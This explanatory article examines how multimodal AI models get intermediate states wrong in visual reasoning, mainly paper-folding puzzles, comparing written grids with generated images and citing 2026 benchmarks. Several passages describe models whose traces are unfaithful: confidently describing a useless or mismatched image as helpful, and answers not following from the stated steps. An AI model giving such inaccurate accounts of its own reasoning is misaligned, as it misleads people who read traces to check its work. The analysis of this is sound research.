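# Wrong intermediate steps in AI visual reasoning: how written descriptions and generated images fail differently

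## Reasoning traces, intermediate states and models that draw

Many AI models that answer questions about pictures first work through the problem in steps. These steps make up a *reasoning trace* (also called a chain of thought), which may consist of text alone or of text and images. On a spatial problem, the trace usually includes *intermediate states*, which are claims about how things stand partway through, such as where the holes in a sheet of paper are after one unfolding or what a stack of blocks looks like from the left. Models can get intermediate states wrong, present them as fact, and still reach the right answer. This is a practical problem because people read traces to check answers and to find out how a model arrived at them.

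*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical paper-folding puzzle. Someone folds a sheet of paper in half, top over bottom, turns down the top-left corner, and then punches one square hole near the bottom left, away from the turned-down corner. The task is to work out how many holes the sheet has when unfolded. The answer is two, not the four that two folds might suggest, because the punch went through only two layers.

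A model that Wu and colleagues trained answered "2" after a trace of several paragraphs and three images. In the trace, the model undoes the folds in reverse order. It first folds the corner back up. That flap has no hole in it, so the sheet is now a half-height rectangle with one hole at the bottom left. The model then folds the top half back up, which adds a mirror-image hole on the other side of the horizontal crease. The model both wrote and drew the intermediate states, "one hole, bottom left" and "two holes, one above the other".

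The one false sentence in this trace puts the crease of the corner fold on "the diagonal connecting the top-left and bottom-left corners", but the line between those corners is the left edge of the sheet. A state that a model presents as fact but that does not match the puzzle is called a *hallucinated state*. This one caused no further error because the next step depended only on whether the hole was on the flap, and the hole was not.

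### Models that write and models that draw

A *vision-language model* takes in images and text but produces only text, so any record it keeps of the half-unfolded sheet has to be in words or symbols. Some of these models can call a tool that crops or enlarges part of the input, but that only rearranges an existing picture. *WM-VLM* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not predict a new state.

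A *unified multimodal model* can both read and generate text and images. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) lists Janus-Pro, BAGEL, OmniGen2, LongCat-Next and LLaDA2.0-Uni among recent examples. *WorldCast* (2026) also includes systems in which a language component writes prompts for a separate image generator. This section uses the narrower sense, in which one model does both the reading and the generating.

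Much of the evidence on drawn states comes from BAGEL, a model ByteDance released in 2025 and described in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). BAGEL produces text as most language models do, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from everything before it. It produces images by *flow matching*. It starts with noise, a set of random numbers in place of a compressed image. It then predicts in which direction to shift all the numbers at once, takes a small step that way, and repeats until the noise has become a clean compressed image, which a decoder expands into pixels.

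The network learns this from examples of the path from noise to image. Zha and colleagues, who use the same technique in a smaller model, give the formula. Let ε be random noise and *z* the clean image. Each training example is a mixture, (1 − *t*)ε + *tz*, which is pure noise at *t* = 0 and the clean image at *t* = 1. The network receives the mixture and has to predict *z* − ε, the straight-line direction from the noise to the image.

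BAGEL uses one set of weights to process text and read images, and another to generate images. Both work on the same sequence, and at every layer each can use what the other has processed. When BAGEL finishes an image, it replaces the noisy version in the sequence with the clean one, so later text and images can depend on it just as they can depend on earlier text. BAGEL does not check its text or its images against the rules of folding. It learns to produce likely text and likely images, and a likely image of a half-open sheet can have a hole in the wrong place.

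### Three ways of keeping track

Wu and colleagues treat a trace as a series of pairs, (*r*₁, *o*₁), (*r*₂, *o*₂) and so on, where *r* is a step of reasoning and *o* is an observation of the puzzle's world after that step. There are three kinds of trace, which differ in the form of *o*.

In *verbal world modelling* the observation is text, such as coordinates or a grid of characters. In one folding example, a three-by-three grid represents the sheet, with 1 for paper with a hole, 0 for paper without one and −1 for no paper. When a flap opens to the right, the middle row changes from "1, −1, −1" to "1, 1, −1". A second grid records the shape of each hole.

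In *visual world modelling*, the model draws the same moment as a picture of the partly opened sheet, with both holes visible. This produces an *interleaved trace*, in which text and generated images alternate. Zhu and colleagues also test two other uses of generated images. In one, the model first draws an aid, such as a coordinate grid over the original picture, and then reasons in text. In the other, the drawing itself is the answer.

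In *implicit world modelling*, the trace contains no observations. It goes from "undo the second fold" to "undo the first fold" to a count, and any tracking of the holes happens inside the network. For mazes, Wu and colleagues produced such traces by replacing every coordinate with a mask token. They acknowledge that the boundary with verbal world modelling is blurry, because ordinary reasoning text often partly describes the current state.

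### True of the puzzle, true of the model

An intermediate state can be judged on two separate properties, fidelity and faithfulness. It has *fidelity* if it matches the true state of the puzzle. This is easy to check for synthetic puzzles, since a program can unfold the sheet and compare. *Faithfulness* means that the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Reading the trace can't establish this; it takes an experiment on the model, such as changing a state and seeing whether the answer changes too.

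Suppose someone folds a sheet in half twice and punches one hole through all four layers, leaving four holes when it is unfolded. A model might settle on "four" immediately, because two folds usually mean four holes, and then write out a correct unfolding from one hole to two to four. This trace has perfect fidelity because its states are correct, but it is not faithful, because the model didn't use them to reach its answer. A second model might forget to mirror the hole at the first unfolding, write down one hole where there should be two, double it at the next step and answer "two". This trace has poor fidelity, but it is faithful because the answer came from the incorrect states. It is arguably more useful than the first to someone trying to find the fault.

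A correct final answer does not guarantee either property. *Same Space or Not* (2026) gave models four views of a scene, one of which contradicts the others, and asked them to pick the odd one out and explain the choice. GPT-6 Astra Pro, an OpenAI model from autumn 2026, picked the right view 39.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people. When the evidence in the explanation also had to be factual and sufficient, its score fell to 34.9%. When the altered view had a rotated object, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate of correct picks, 9.54%, but only 1.16% came with adequate evidence.

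Drawn states show a similar but larger gap. Zha and colleagues added a small image-generating branch to a vision-language model and trained it on mental rotation puzzles. The branch produces each state in the numerical form that the model's image encoder uses, so the researchers could test whether the state matched the correct one better than it matched other candidates. On rotations of three-dimensional shapes unlike those in training, only 13.4% of states passed this test, yet 71.8% of the answers were right. Even when the state failed the test, the model answered correctly 69.5% of the time. The model may still have used its states, since an imprecise state could carry enough information to choose among a few options, and accuracy dropped sharply when Zha and colleagues removed or corrupted the states. On familiar two-dimensional shapes, 96.5% of the states passed, and accuracy was only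 35.7% when they did not.

### One model, three kinds of trace

In a study published in January 2026, Wu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance Seed tested whether it helps a model to draw its intermediate states instead of writing them. They gave one base model, BAGEL, *supervised fine-tuning* (further training on worked examples to imitate), keeping the problems the same and varying the kind of trace. This is a more controlled test than comparing commercial models, which differ in almost everything else as well. The researchers expected drawn states to be more informative on tasks grounded in the physical world, and to reflect knowledge that text lacks. For example, the internet has plenty of videos of people folding paper but few detailed verbal accounts of it.

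For the folding and cube problems, a program generated each worked solution from a template. The experimenters then inserted the states as images or as character grids, or left them out, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro make the text read more naturally. The training sets contained only 2,357 folding problems and 2,500 cube problems. The folding problems used for training had one to four folds on grids of three to eight cells a side, while every folding problem in the test had four folds and the largest grid.

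One worked example printed in the paper contains an error. Its final grid correctly has a left-pointing triangle in the middle column and a right-pointing one in the right column, but the text just above the grid reverses them. The final count is still correct. A model that imitates such examples may well learn that a sentence and the state beside it need not agree.

The tasks make up a suite called VisWorld-Eval. The first five in the table require the model to simulate a change, and the last two require it to reconstruct a whole from partial views. The scores are percentages for two models of the time, neither trained on the tasks.

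| Task | What the model has to do | Test problems | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | Count the holes in a punched sheet after unfolding | 480 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| Multi-hop manipulation | Apply a list of changes to a scene of objects, then answer a question about the result | 480 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Ball tracking | Follow a ball that bounces off walls and name the hole it enters | 1,024 | 44.7 | 34.8 |
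| Maze | Find a path through a five-by-five maze | 480 | 33.5 | 0.6 |
| Sokoban | Push a box onto a goal square | 480 | 90.2 | 62.8 |
| Cube projection | Count the cubes of one colour that could be visible from a side not shown | 480 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Real-world spatial reasoning | Work out from several photographs where things lie relative to the camera | 522 | 49.6 | 44.8 |

Wu and colleagues compared all three kinds of trace only on folding, cubes, mazes and Sokoban. They left out verbal world modelling for multi-hop manipulation and ball tracking because models cannot reliably specify the coordinates in text, and for the photographs because text cannot fully describe a new view of a real room. In the three-way comparison, drawn states did better on folding and cubes but had no clear advantage on mazes and Sokoban.

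Two further experiments tested objections to this result. The first tested whether BAGEL was weak at generating text because so much of its training was on pictures. The group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with the same underlying language model, on the same text traces for three of the tasks, and it did about as well as BAGEL did with text. The second tested whether written traces only needed better training, using *reinforcement learning on checked answers*, which rewards traces whose final answer is correct. All kinds of trace improved and the gap remained, even though this stage optimised only the text and kept image generation close to its previous state.

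### How old the scores are

The scores in the table need careful interpretation. The folding test uses only the hardest problems and asks for a number, while the cube example in the paper offers four options, so guessing would score about 25% there. BAGEL scored only 26.8% on cubes before fine-tuning. Both tasks are adapted from an earlier benchmark, SpatialViz-Bench, on which people score about 82% overall, according to Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page.

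The scores also come from 2025 models. As of April 2026, the newest models on the leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain were Gemini 3 and GPT 5.1, and newer models may score quite differently. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests how well models combine several views of a scene. On one of its three-dimensional tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 6% and its much later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56%, but on another the two were about level, at 42% and 40%.

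Results for newer models on related tests are uneven. In *SpaceAct* (2026), a model acts step by step in a three-dimensional environment and sees the result of each action. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 93.2% of the tasks in autumn 2026, and GPT-6 Astra completed 84.1%. The feedback presumably helps, since the model doesn't have to imagine every state. On the static puzzles in *PolyComp* (2026), which are about shapes made of cubes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 39.4% in August, compared with 25% for guessing.

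The nearest equivalent for folding itself is a small set of questions in *BabyVision* (2026), a test of basic visual skills. In January the best model got 50.0% of them right and people got 95.8%. By November, *ResVision* (2026) had raised the average of four models on BabyVision's spatial questions, including folding, from 39.7% to 68.1% with a method that resizes the picture and inspects it more closely. So at least some of the errors on such puzzles probably come from misreading the picture, before the model starts unfolding.

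## How a wrong intermediate state arises and spreads

A model that reads the puzzle correctly can still go wrong in two ways at each step. It can choose the wrong operation, such as mirroring a hole across the wrong crease. It can also choose the right one but record the result incorrectly, by writing a 1 in the wrong cell of a grid or drawing the new hole too far left. In the notation (*r*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ), the first mistake is in the reasoning step *r* and the second is in the observation *o*. Wu and colleagues use this division to put a limit on the error in the final answer.

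### Reasoning errors and world-modelling errors

Their theorem compares the model with an ideal reasoner that always produces correct traces. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as the model gives less probability to what the ideal reasoner would produce:

KL(*p*(*A* | *Q*, *I*) ‖ *p*θ(*A* | *Q*, *I*)) ≤ Σ E[KL(*p*(*r*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ) ‖ *p*θ(*r*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ))] + Σ E[KL(*p*(*o*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ) ‖ *p*θ(*o*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ))]

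Here *p* is the ideal reasoner, *p*θ is the model, *A* is the answer, *Q* and *I* are the question and its picture, and *R*ᵢ is everything before step *i*. E is an average over the ideal reasoner's traces. The left side is the error in the answer. The first sum is the *reasoning error*, which is how badly the model chooses each next step, including the final answer, when everything so far is correct. The second sum is the *world-modelling error*, which is how badly the model states the result of each step.

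The error in the answer can't exceed the error in the whole trace, because ignoring part of an output can only hide differences. The chain rule of probability then splits the error in the whole trace exactly into the two sums.

Because this is an upper bound, the model's answers must be close to the ideal ones if both sums are small, but they may be good or bad if the sums are large. In the simplest case, a puzzle has exactly one correct trace and one correct answer. The inequality then means that the model's chance of a right answer is at least its chance of a completely correct trace. It doesn't determine how often the model reaches the right answer from a faulty trace.

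The bound doesn't justify ranking written states against drawn ones either. A smaller sum for images would mean a better guarantee, but accuracy could still be higher with text. The sums also include harmless differences, because a model that words a correct step differently from the ideal reasoner has a positive reasoning error.

Faulty intermediate states tend to accompany wrong answers. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkMorph-SSL*, trained BAGEL to draw intermediate views, then had a judge check the images for critical defects without seeing the final answers. The test covered 150 problems about photographed scenes, with eight traces for each. The model's answer was wrong in 67.8% of traces with a defective image and in 47.4% of the others. About a third of the traces with defective images still ended in a correct answer, though some of those answers must be lucky guesses, since the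 questions are multiple choice. Harder problems may produce both worse images and more wrong answers, so the 20-point gap doesn't measure how much the defective images hurt accuracy.

### Why stating a state can help

A trace with no observations has no world-modelling error, because the second sum is empty. But its reasoning steps are harder, since a model that has not written down where the holes are must work that out again inside the network each time a step depends on their positions.

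Wu and colleagues define the benefit of stating the earlier states as how much they reduce uncertainty about the next reasoning step. This benefit is never negative, and it is limited both by how much the observations reveal about the true states and by how much information about those states the next step requires. In the puzzle with the turned-down corner, the next step depended only on whether the hole was on the flap. A drawing of that moment also has to show the sheet's outline and the hole's exact size and position. Any of these details could be wrong, and they could not help with that step.

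The theorem's "never negative" result applies to the ideal reasoner, whose observations are always correct. A false observation can make the next step worse.

The benefit is exactly zero when every observation, including the starting picture, fully reveals the state and every move has only one possible result. The start and the list of moves then already determine the later states, so stating them adds no information. Wu and colleagues present this corollary as consistent with their results on simple mazes, where drawing the path so far did not help. They add that it assumes sufficient data and model capacity.

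That assumption matters because paper folding is deterministic too. The input shows the folds and the punched hole, and the sheet can look only one way when someone opens it. Intermediate pictures helped with folding, even though the corollary implies they should be useless there. The likely explanation is that the corollary is about the information in the input, and a model trained on a couple of thousand puzzles lacks the skill to extract it. Similarly, two numbers determine their product, but most people doing long multiplication still write down the partial results. We therefore can't use the corollary to predict which deterministic puzzles will benefit from explicit states.

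To explain why drawn states could be easier to learn, Wu and colleagues rely on what the model learned before fine-tuning. They derive a second bound, on how much worse the fine-tuned model does than the best possible one. One term accounts for the limited number of training examples, and another grows with the distance between the original training data and the new task. That distance would be smaller for images if the original data contained more folding in videos than in text, which is plausible. But they do not measure the distance for either form, so the bound does not establish that drawn states are easier to learn.

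### How errors accumulate

The usual way to estimate the effect of many small errors is to multiply the chances of getting each step right. If a model gets each of four unfolding steps right 90% of the time, it gets all four right 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66%. At 70% a step, that falls to about 24%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula, (1 − ε)ᴺ for *N* steps with an error rate of ε per step, and states that it assumes errors at different steps are independent and the answer is right only when every step is right.

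The assumption that steps are independent is fairly easy to avoid. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) multiplies conditional probabilities, each being the chance of getting a step right given that all the previous steps were right. If each of those chances is 90%, the result for four steps is still 66%. The average error rate over all steps is not a valid substitute for the error rate in a trace that is still correct, because the average includes steps that follow a mistake.

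In reasoning traces analysed in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), 3.1% of steps contained a state-tracking error when the previous step was correct, compared with 8.9% when the previous step had an error. Errors therefore cluster. For a given average error rate, clustering concentrates errors in fewer traces, so more traces have none, and a trace with one error is likely to contain others.

The second assumption is less realistic, since a model can reach the right answer from a faulty trace. In the simple case of one correct trace, 66% would be the lowest accuracy consistent with those step rates.

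In paper-folding puzzles, the rules of the puzzle spread an error. Suppose someone folds a sheet in half four times and punches one hole through all sixteen layers. The correct count is 1 hole at first, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 as the sheet opens. A model that omits the mirrored hole at the first unfolding, but does everything else correctly, gets 1, 2, 4 and 8. That one mistake makes all four states after unfolding begins false and halves the final answer. A model that misses a single hole at the last unfolding gets 15, with only one false state. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. A checker that compares each state with the truth would find four errors in the first trace, while one that checks whether each state follows from the previous one would find only the first.

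Other errors do not affect the final answer. The folding questions in Wu and colleagues' tests ask for the total number of holes, the number of holes of a certain shape, or the difference between two such numbers, so a hole in the wrong position or a triangle pointing the wrong way may not change the total.

A model may also become less reliable after a mistake for reasons unrelated to the puzzle's rules. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes *self-conditioning*, in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Adding step-by-step reasoning to that history did not remove the effect in the Gemma3 models tested, although this setup is hard to interpret, according to the study. For example, if the experimenter inserts a wrong result after correct reasoning, the test partly measures how the model handles a contradiction.

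Early mistakes seem particularly hard to undo. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that final accuracy fell by 40% on average when the first reasoning step was wrong, judging that step by the answer the model gave from it alone. Difficult questions would produce both wrong first steps and wrong final answers, but difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole fall, which was 33% among the easiest third of questions and 43% among the hardest. None of this evidence comes from folding or cube puzzles.

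### Where the confident tone may come from

A model can describe a useless image as if it were helpful. One test question in Gu and colleagues' paper shows a patterned cube and asks which of four flat nets could not fold into it. Their model wrote that it would generate a depth view, produced an almost uniformly blue image, and wrote that this view "makes the cube's geometry clearer". It then described which face was in front and which was on each side, and chose the wrong net.

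In another example, the model had to count cars at a festival. Its text introduced an overlay that would show only the cars, but the overlay it drew highlighted a person with an umbrella. The text then described two cars in the background as if the overlay had isolated them. Two was the correct count, but the model chose four as its final answer. Gu and colleagues write that the description was based on the wrong overlay, but that overlay didn't show the cars, so the model may have taken them from the original photograph.

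The way researchers produce training traces may partly explain this assurance. The images usually exist before the text. For ball tracking and Sokoban, Wu and colleagues gave ByteDance's Seed 1.6 model successive frames and asked it to explain what happened between them. The folding and cube traces also began with a correct solution. A trace made this way need not express doubt about its states.

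Gu and colleagues used a separate vision-language model to write their traces, and they published its instructions. They gave it the question, the correct answer and the finished intermediate images. They told it to announce each view and explain why it was needed before describing it, and to withhold the answer until the last block of text. It also had to present the images as its own work, never as provided or given. These instructions make sense if the trained model will produce the images itself. But in the resulting examples, the announced view normally appears as planned, and the text then gives the answer based on it.

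A model trained to imitate thousands of such traces could learn to describe the image specified in its earlier text, whether or not it generated that image. This is an inference, because neither group trained a second model on traces that included doubts about the intermediate states to see whether its tone changed.

Supervised fine-tuning also gives the model no practice with its own mistakes, because it trains the model to continue from correct partial traces. In use, the model has to continue from whatever it has just written or drawn.

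There are some exceptions. Wu and colleagues added detours to the Sokoban traces, in which the player walks into a wall, reflects on this and backtracks to the best route. These should help a model recover from a bad move, but they probably help it less in recognising a false state, because the picture of the player at the wall is still accurate. The cube traces also include a revision. They first show the cubes whose colours are certain, then redraw the view to mark cubes that might be hidden. Because this revision is a standard part of the template, it may teach the model to make a second drawing without teaching it to check the first.

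### The pattern across seven tasks

Wu and colleagues found that drawing helps on some tasks and not on others, as expected if explicit states involve a trade-off. The table shows BAGEL's accuracy before any training on the tasks and after fine-tuning with drawn states. The increase between these two columns includes the general effect of training. The last column compares drawing with the other kinds of trace after the same fine-tuning.

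| Task | What a state has to record | Before (%) | With drawn states (%) | Did drawing help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | Outline of the sheet, position and shape of the holes | 11.2 | 39.2 | Yes |
| Multi-hop manipulation | Objects, colours and relative positions | 31.6 | 66.6 | Yes, compared with no explicit states |
| Ball tracking | Position and direction of the ball | 19.4 | 57.6 | Yes, compared with no explicit states |
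| Cube projection | The stack as seen from another side | 26.8 | 76.8 | Yes |
| Real-world spatial reasoning | A new view of a room | 27.2 | 38.4 | On two of six question types, compared with no explicit states |
| Maze | One position | 0.0 | 70.6 | No |
| Sokoban | Positions of the player and the box | 0.2 | 39.3 | No |

The results for real scenes are the most mixed. Drawing raised overall accuracy by only 3.6 points. It raised accuracy from 46.5% to 60.9% on questions about where an object is relative to the camera, and from 37.3% to 54.4% on questions about a region of the room. On the other four types, which include relations between two objects and between two camera positions, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.5 points. Wu and colleagues blame weak spatial understanding in the text and poor image quality.

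Wu and colleagues explain that in mazes and Sokoban, a few coordinates record everything that matters, and text commonly uses such coordinates. In mazes, traces with the coordinates hidden did slightly better than the rest, and probes could recover the hidden positions from the model's internal activations. This fits the theory, but the theory could also have explained other results. Following a bouncing ball also takes only a position and a direction, yet drawing helped there. The explanation in that case is that models struggle to read exact coordinates from a picture and calculate with them. A more demanding test would add boxes to Sokoban without changing its rules, to see whether drawing starts to help as the state becomes harder to write down.

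Three of the tasks had no version with written states, as the table indicates, so the gains there could come from having explicit states at all and don't show that images are better than text. On the grid puzzles, the traces with images also kept the coordinates in their text, so that result shows that pictures added little to written positions. Most of the evidence for drawing over writing comes from the folding and cube tasks, where a picture replaced a written grid and did better.

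Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which matched BAGEL on text traces, also did worse on folding, cubes and object manipulation than BAGEL did with drawn states. We can infer little from that control about much stronger language models, whose written records might be better. Without any training on Sokoban, Gemini 3 Pro scored more than twice as high on it as BAGEL did after fine-tuning with images.

Drawn states also stayed ahead of written ones on these three tasks after reinforcement learning, during which the model continues from its own states, including wrong ones. But the reward depends on the final answer, so a false state that leads to a correct answer is rewarded as much as a true one. The training also left some written grids malformed. Because the reward trained only the text, the experiment doesn't show how much drawn states could improve.

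All the models in this study that drew their intermediate states started from BAGEL, and the pattern may partly reflect that choice. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026), image generation helped two unified models on different tasks. *MentisOculi* (2026), which tests longer visual problems that are hard to put into words, found no visual aid that reliably beat text alone.

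## Paper folding: how written states go wrong

The written record that did worse than pictures on paper folding is a pair of grids. In the traces Wu and colleagues used for training, one grid marks missing paper with −1 and holes with 1. The other labels each hole as a circle, star, diamond, square or triangle, and a triangle's label includes the direction it points.

Each test puzzle has four folds and uses eight-by-eight grids, which have 64 entries each. A trace that records the folded sheet and the result of each unfolding needs ten grids, or 640 entries. If a model got one entry in a thousand wrong, and these errors were independent, about 47% of its traces would contain at least one false entry.

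People find this kind of puzzle fairly easy. They scored 93.75% on the folding problems in SpatialViz-Bench, the source of the task, while the best of 27 models in 2025 scored 43.33%.

### How a hole reflects

Unfolding a flap copies each hole that went through it to the other side of the crease. With rows numbered from the top and columns from the left, unfolding across a vertical crease between columns *c* and *c* + 1 copies a hole in column *j* to column 2*c* + 1 − *j* in the same row. A horizontal crease changes the row number in the same way and keeps the column. Holes outside the area the flap covered are not copied.

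The direction of a triangle follows a separate rule. A vertical crease swaps left and right, and a horizontal crease swaps up and down. A left-pointing triangle points right when reflected across a vertical crease but still points left when reflected across a horizontal one. Some puzzles also have diagonal creases. A crease from top left to bottom right swaps rows and columns, so left becomes up and right becomes down.

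Suppose someone folds the top row of a three-by-three sheet down over the middle row, then folds the right column over the middle column. They punch a left-pointing triangle in the centre square and a circle in the bottom-left square. The two grids for each moment are shown below, with L and R for triangles that point left and right, and O for the circle.

```
Folded, punched     Right column open     Top row open

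-1  -1  -1          -1  -1  -1             0   1   1
 0   1  -1           0   1   1             0   1   1
 1   0  -1           1   0   0             1   0   0

 .   .   .           .   .   .             .   L   R
 .   L   .           .   L   R             .   L   R
 O   .   .           O   .   .             O   .   .
```

The triangle went through four layers and leaves four holes, while the circle went through one layer and leaves one hole. When the right column opens, the new triangle points right. When the top row opens, each triangle in the middle row gets a copy that points the same way as the original.

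These grids don't record some of what the next step requires, such as how many layers lie under a square or where the next crease runs, so the model has to get that from the input picture each time. They also have one entry per square, although a turned-down corner can cover half a square. Wu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that the holes can be tracked in text but the outline of a partly opened sheet is hard to describe.

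### A written trace that fails

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference between written and drawn states with two traces for the same puzzle, one from a model trained on grids and one from a model trained on pictures. The puzzle is to subtract the number of right-pointing triangles from the number of left-pointing ones. Both models answered −1. The printed traces leave out the last part of the unfolding.

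The written trace records the shapes as follows, with X for a diamond and D for a downward-pointing triangle. The last grid shows what the second unfolding should have produced and is not part of the trace.

```
Folded        One unfolding     Two unfoldings     Correct version

.  .  .       .  .  .           .  D  R            .  X  X
.  X  .       .  X  X           .  X  X            .  X  X
.  L  .       .  L  R           .  L  R            .  L  R
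```

The trace contains a contradiction before the first unfolding step. The upper hole is a diamond in the grid but a square in the text that follows, so at least one of these is wrong. The mistake does not affect the answer because the question is only about triangles.

The model then undoes the last fold, which it describes as the right half of the paper folded onto the left. In the text, the square is on the side that stays still and the triangle is on the flap, so only the triangle gets a copy, making three holes. This is impossible, since both holes are in the same column and a punch there goes through both layers. But the written grid is more accurate than the reasoning that supposedly produced it. It has four holes, with a copy of each hole in the right column, and the new triangle correctly points right.

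The second unfolding opens the top of the sheet upwards. Only the top row is missing, so the crease runs between the top and middle rows, and the top row should receive copies of the two diamonds. The model makes several errors instead:

- It writes that the right-pointing triangle is on the folded top section. The grid it has just written has this triangle in the bottom row, which the flap did not cover.
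- It claims that reflection across a horizontal line turns a right-pointing triangle into a downward-pointing one. The triangle should still point right.
- It places the downward-pointing triangle in the middle column, although the triangle it supposedly copied is in the right column and a horizontal crease keeps a hole in its column.
- It adds a right-pointing triangle at the top right that its text never mentions.

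The change from right to down would be correct for a diagonal crease from top left to bottom right, so the model may have applied the rule for a different kind of fold. Copying the bottom row to the top, as if the crease ran through the middle of the sheet, would produce the unexplained triangle at the top right. The text does describe the top "half" coming down, although a sheet with three rows has no grid line through its middle. These explanations are guesses, but if they are right, the errors are less arbitrary than they look.

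The grid that records paper and holes has no errors after either unfolding. The top row correctly has two holes. Only their shapes are wrong, so a question about the total number of holes at this point would get the right answer, six.

### Is −1 correct?

If the first grid has the triangle in the correct place, we can work out the answer from the folded sheet. The right column gets a right-pointing copy of the triangle. Opening the top row adds no triangles. According to the other trace, the remaining vertical fold put the left column over the middle one, so the left column also gets a right-pointing copy. The triangles in the bottom row then point right, left, right. With one left-pointing triangle and two right-pointing ones, the difference is −1.

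This leaves the first fold, which neither printed trace reaches. The other three folds account for all nine squares, so the first fold probably turned down a corner. The drawn trace mentions a small diagonal cut near the top, which would fit a top corner that is still folded. If so, the first fold doesn't affect the triangles in the bottom row, and −1 is very likely correct.

The written trace does not support that answer, though. Correctly opening the left column from the false grid would give one left-pointing triangle and three right-pointing ones, a difference of −2. To reach −1, the model must have made another mistake that cancelled the first, or taken the answer from somewhere other than the grid. For example, it could have failed to copy the triangle into the left column, since the false grid contains one left-pointing triangle and two right-pointing ones.

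### The same puzzle with drawn states

The text in the drawn trace is no better. It has the last fold going left over right, where the written trace has right over left. It says that the flap is blank and that opening it therefore creates no new holes. For the next unfolding, it lists among the existing shapes a right-pointing triangle that it has not mentioned before. It then copies both triangles upwards, which would make four, but the following paragraph refers to "the two triangles". That paragraph also says that the left flap covered neither of them, when it covered one.

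Wu and colleagues nevertheless mark the pictures of the partly opened sheet as correct. If they are, the right-pointing triangle in the text makes sense, because the model had just drawn it. The final answer also fits the pictures better than the text. Counting from the text gives two triangles of each kind after one paragraph and one of each kind after the next, a difference of 0 both times, while a correct picture of the open sheet gives −1. This suggests the model counted from its pictures, but an intervention would be needed to establish that.

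The two traces differ less than one might expect from the scores. In both, the text is wrong about which holes are on the flap. At the first unfolding, both models also record a correct state after incorrect reasoning. At the second unfolding, the grid becomes incorrect, while the picture remains correct.

The training data may have encouraged this split between text and state. A program computed the states, but a language model reworded the explanations, and at least one explanation contradicts its grid. A model trained on such examples learns from states that are more reliable than the explanations. Wu and colleagues chose these traces to illustrate their point, so we can't infer from a single pair how often either kind of state goes wrong. They measured those error rates for cube projection but not for folding.

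### How far a mistake spreads

In the sheet folded four times, one hole missed at the first unfolding can leave eight missing at the end. An omission at unfolding *k* of *n* can leave up to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ holes missing, but it reaches that maximum only if every later flap covered the missing hole and all of its missing copies. Creases in SpatialViz-Bench fall on random grid lines, so a flap may cover only a narrow strip, and a mistake outside that strip is not copied. In the written trace above, opening the left column would copy the false downward-pointing triangle in the middle column but not the false right-pointing triangle beside it, so two false entries would become three.

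A misplaced hole can therefore lead to a wrong count. If the model writes a hole one column too far from the next crease, the flap may no longer cover it, so unfolding the flap doesn't produce the copy it should.

Extra holes spread in the same way. In *MentalBlackboard*, Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models list every hole in the unfolded sheet, with its shape, size, location and, in most versions, direction. When the folds were described in text, OpenAI's o3 listed too many holes in 48% of the problems and too few in 8%. One cause of the extra holes was copying a hole to a place where the punch had not gone through a second layer. DeepSeek-R1 listed too few holes in 96% of these problems.

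Whether anyone notices a mistake depends on the question. The table shows the answers that five different mistakes would produce in the worked example with the triangle and the circle. The column headings give the correct answers.

| Mistake | Total holes (5) | Left-pointing (2) | Left minus right (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the copy when the right column opens | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Copies the triangle into the right column but leaves it pointing left | 5 | 4 | 4 |
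| Reverses the triangles when the top row opens | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Turns the right-pointing triangle downwards when the top row opens | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Moves the circle to another corner after the last unfolding | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Mistakes about direction don't affect the total. The number of left-pointing triangles can be right even when two holes are missing. In the third case, the model gets the reflection rule wrong for both triangles, but all three answers are still correct because the wrong directions cancel out.

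Such cancellation is common when the question asks for a difference. If the last flap to open has a vertical crease and covered every triangle, opening it pairs each left-pointing triangle with a right-pointing one, and vice versa. The difference between the two counts is then 0, even if the model got some directions wrong earlier. Accuracy on these questions can therefore overstate how well a model has tracked the sheet.

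Other versions of the task check more of the final state. In SpatialViz-Bench, the model chooses among pictures of the unfolded sheet, and the wrong options add, remove or swap rows or columns of holes. The folding task in *MentisOculi* also asks for the unfolded pattern, so a misplaced hole can lead to a wrong answer in both. Multiple choice still helps a model that has only part of the pattern right, since one correct row may be enough to rule out the wrong options.

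MentalBlackboard's open-ended answers give the most detail. When o3 received the folds as images, it scored about 62% on shape and on size, 47% on direction and 41% on location, after deductions for extra holes. It got every hole completely right in only 10% of problems. A hole keeps its shape and size when reflected, but the model has to work out its location and direction for each crease. Yilmaz and colleagues also found that models often listed the unfolding steps in the right order and then failed to apply the symmetry. In the written trace, the model likewise undid the folds in a sensible order but misplaced and misdirected the holes.

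### Fewer examples for the same accuracy

Wu and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of 500 and 1,000 folding puzzles, then tested them on the usual hard puzzles and on a mixture of sizes and numbers of folds. Models trained with drawn states reached about the same accuracy as those trained with written states, with less than a quarter as many examples. The full set has 2,357 puzzles, so this comparison must be between 500 puzzles with drawn states and all 2,357 with written ones.

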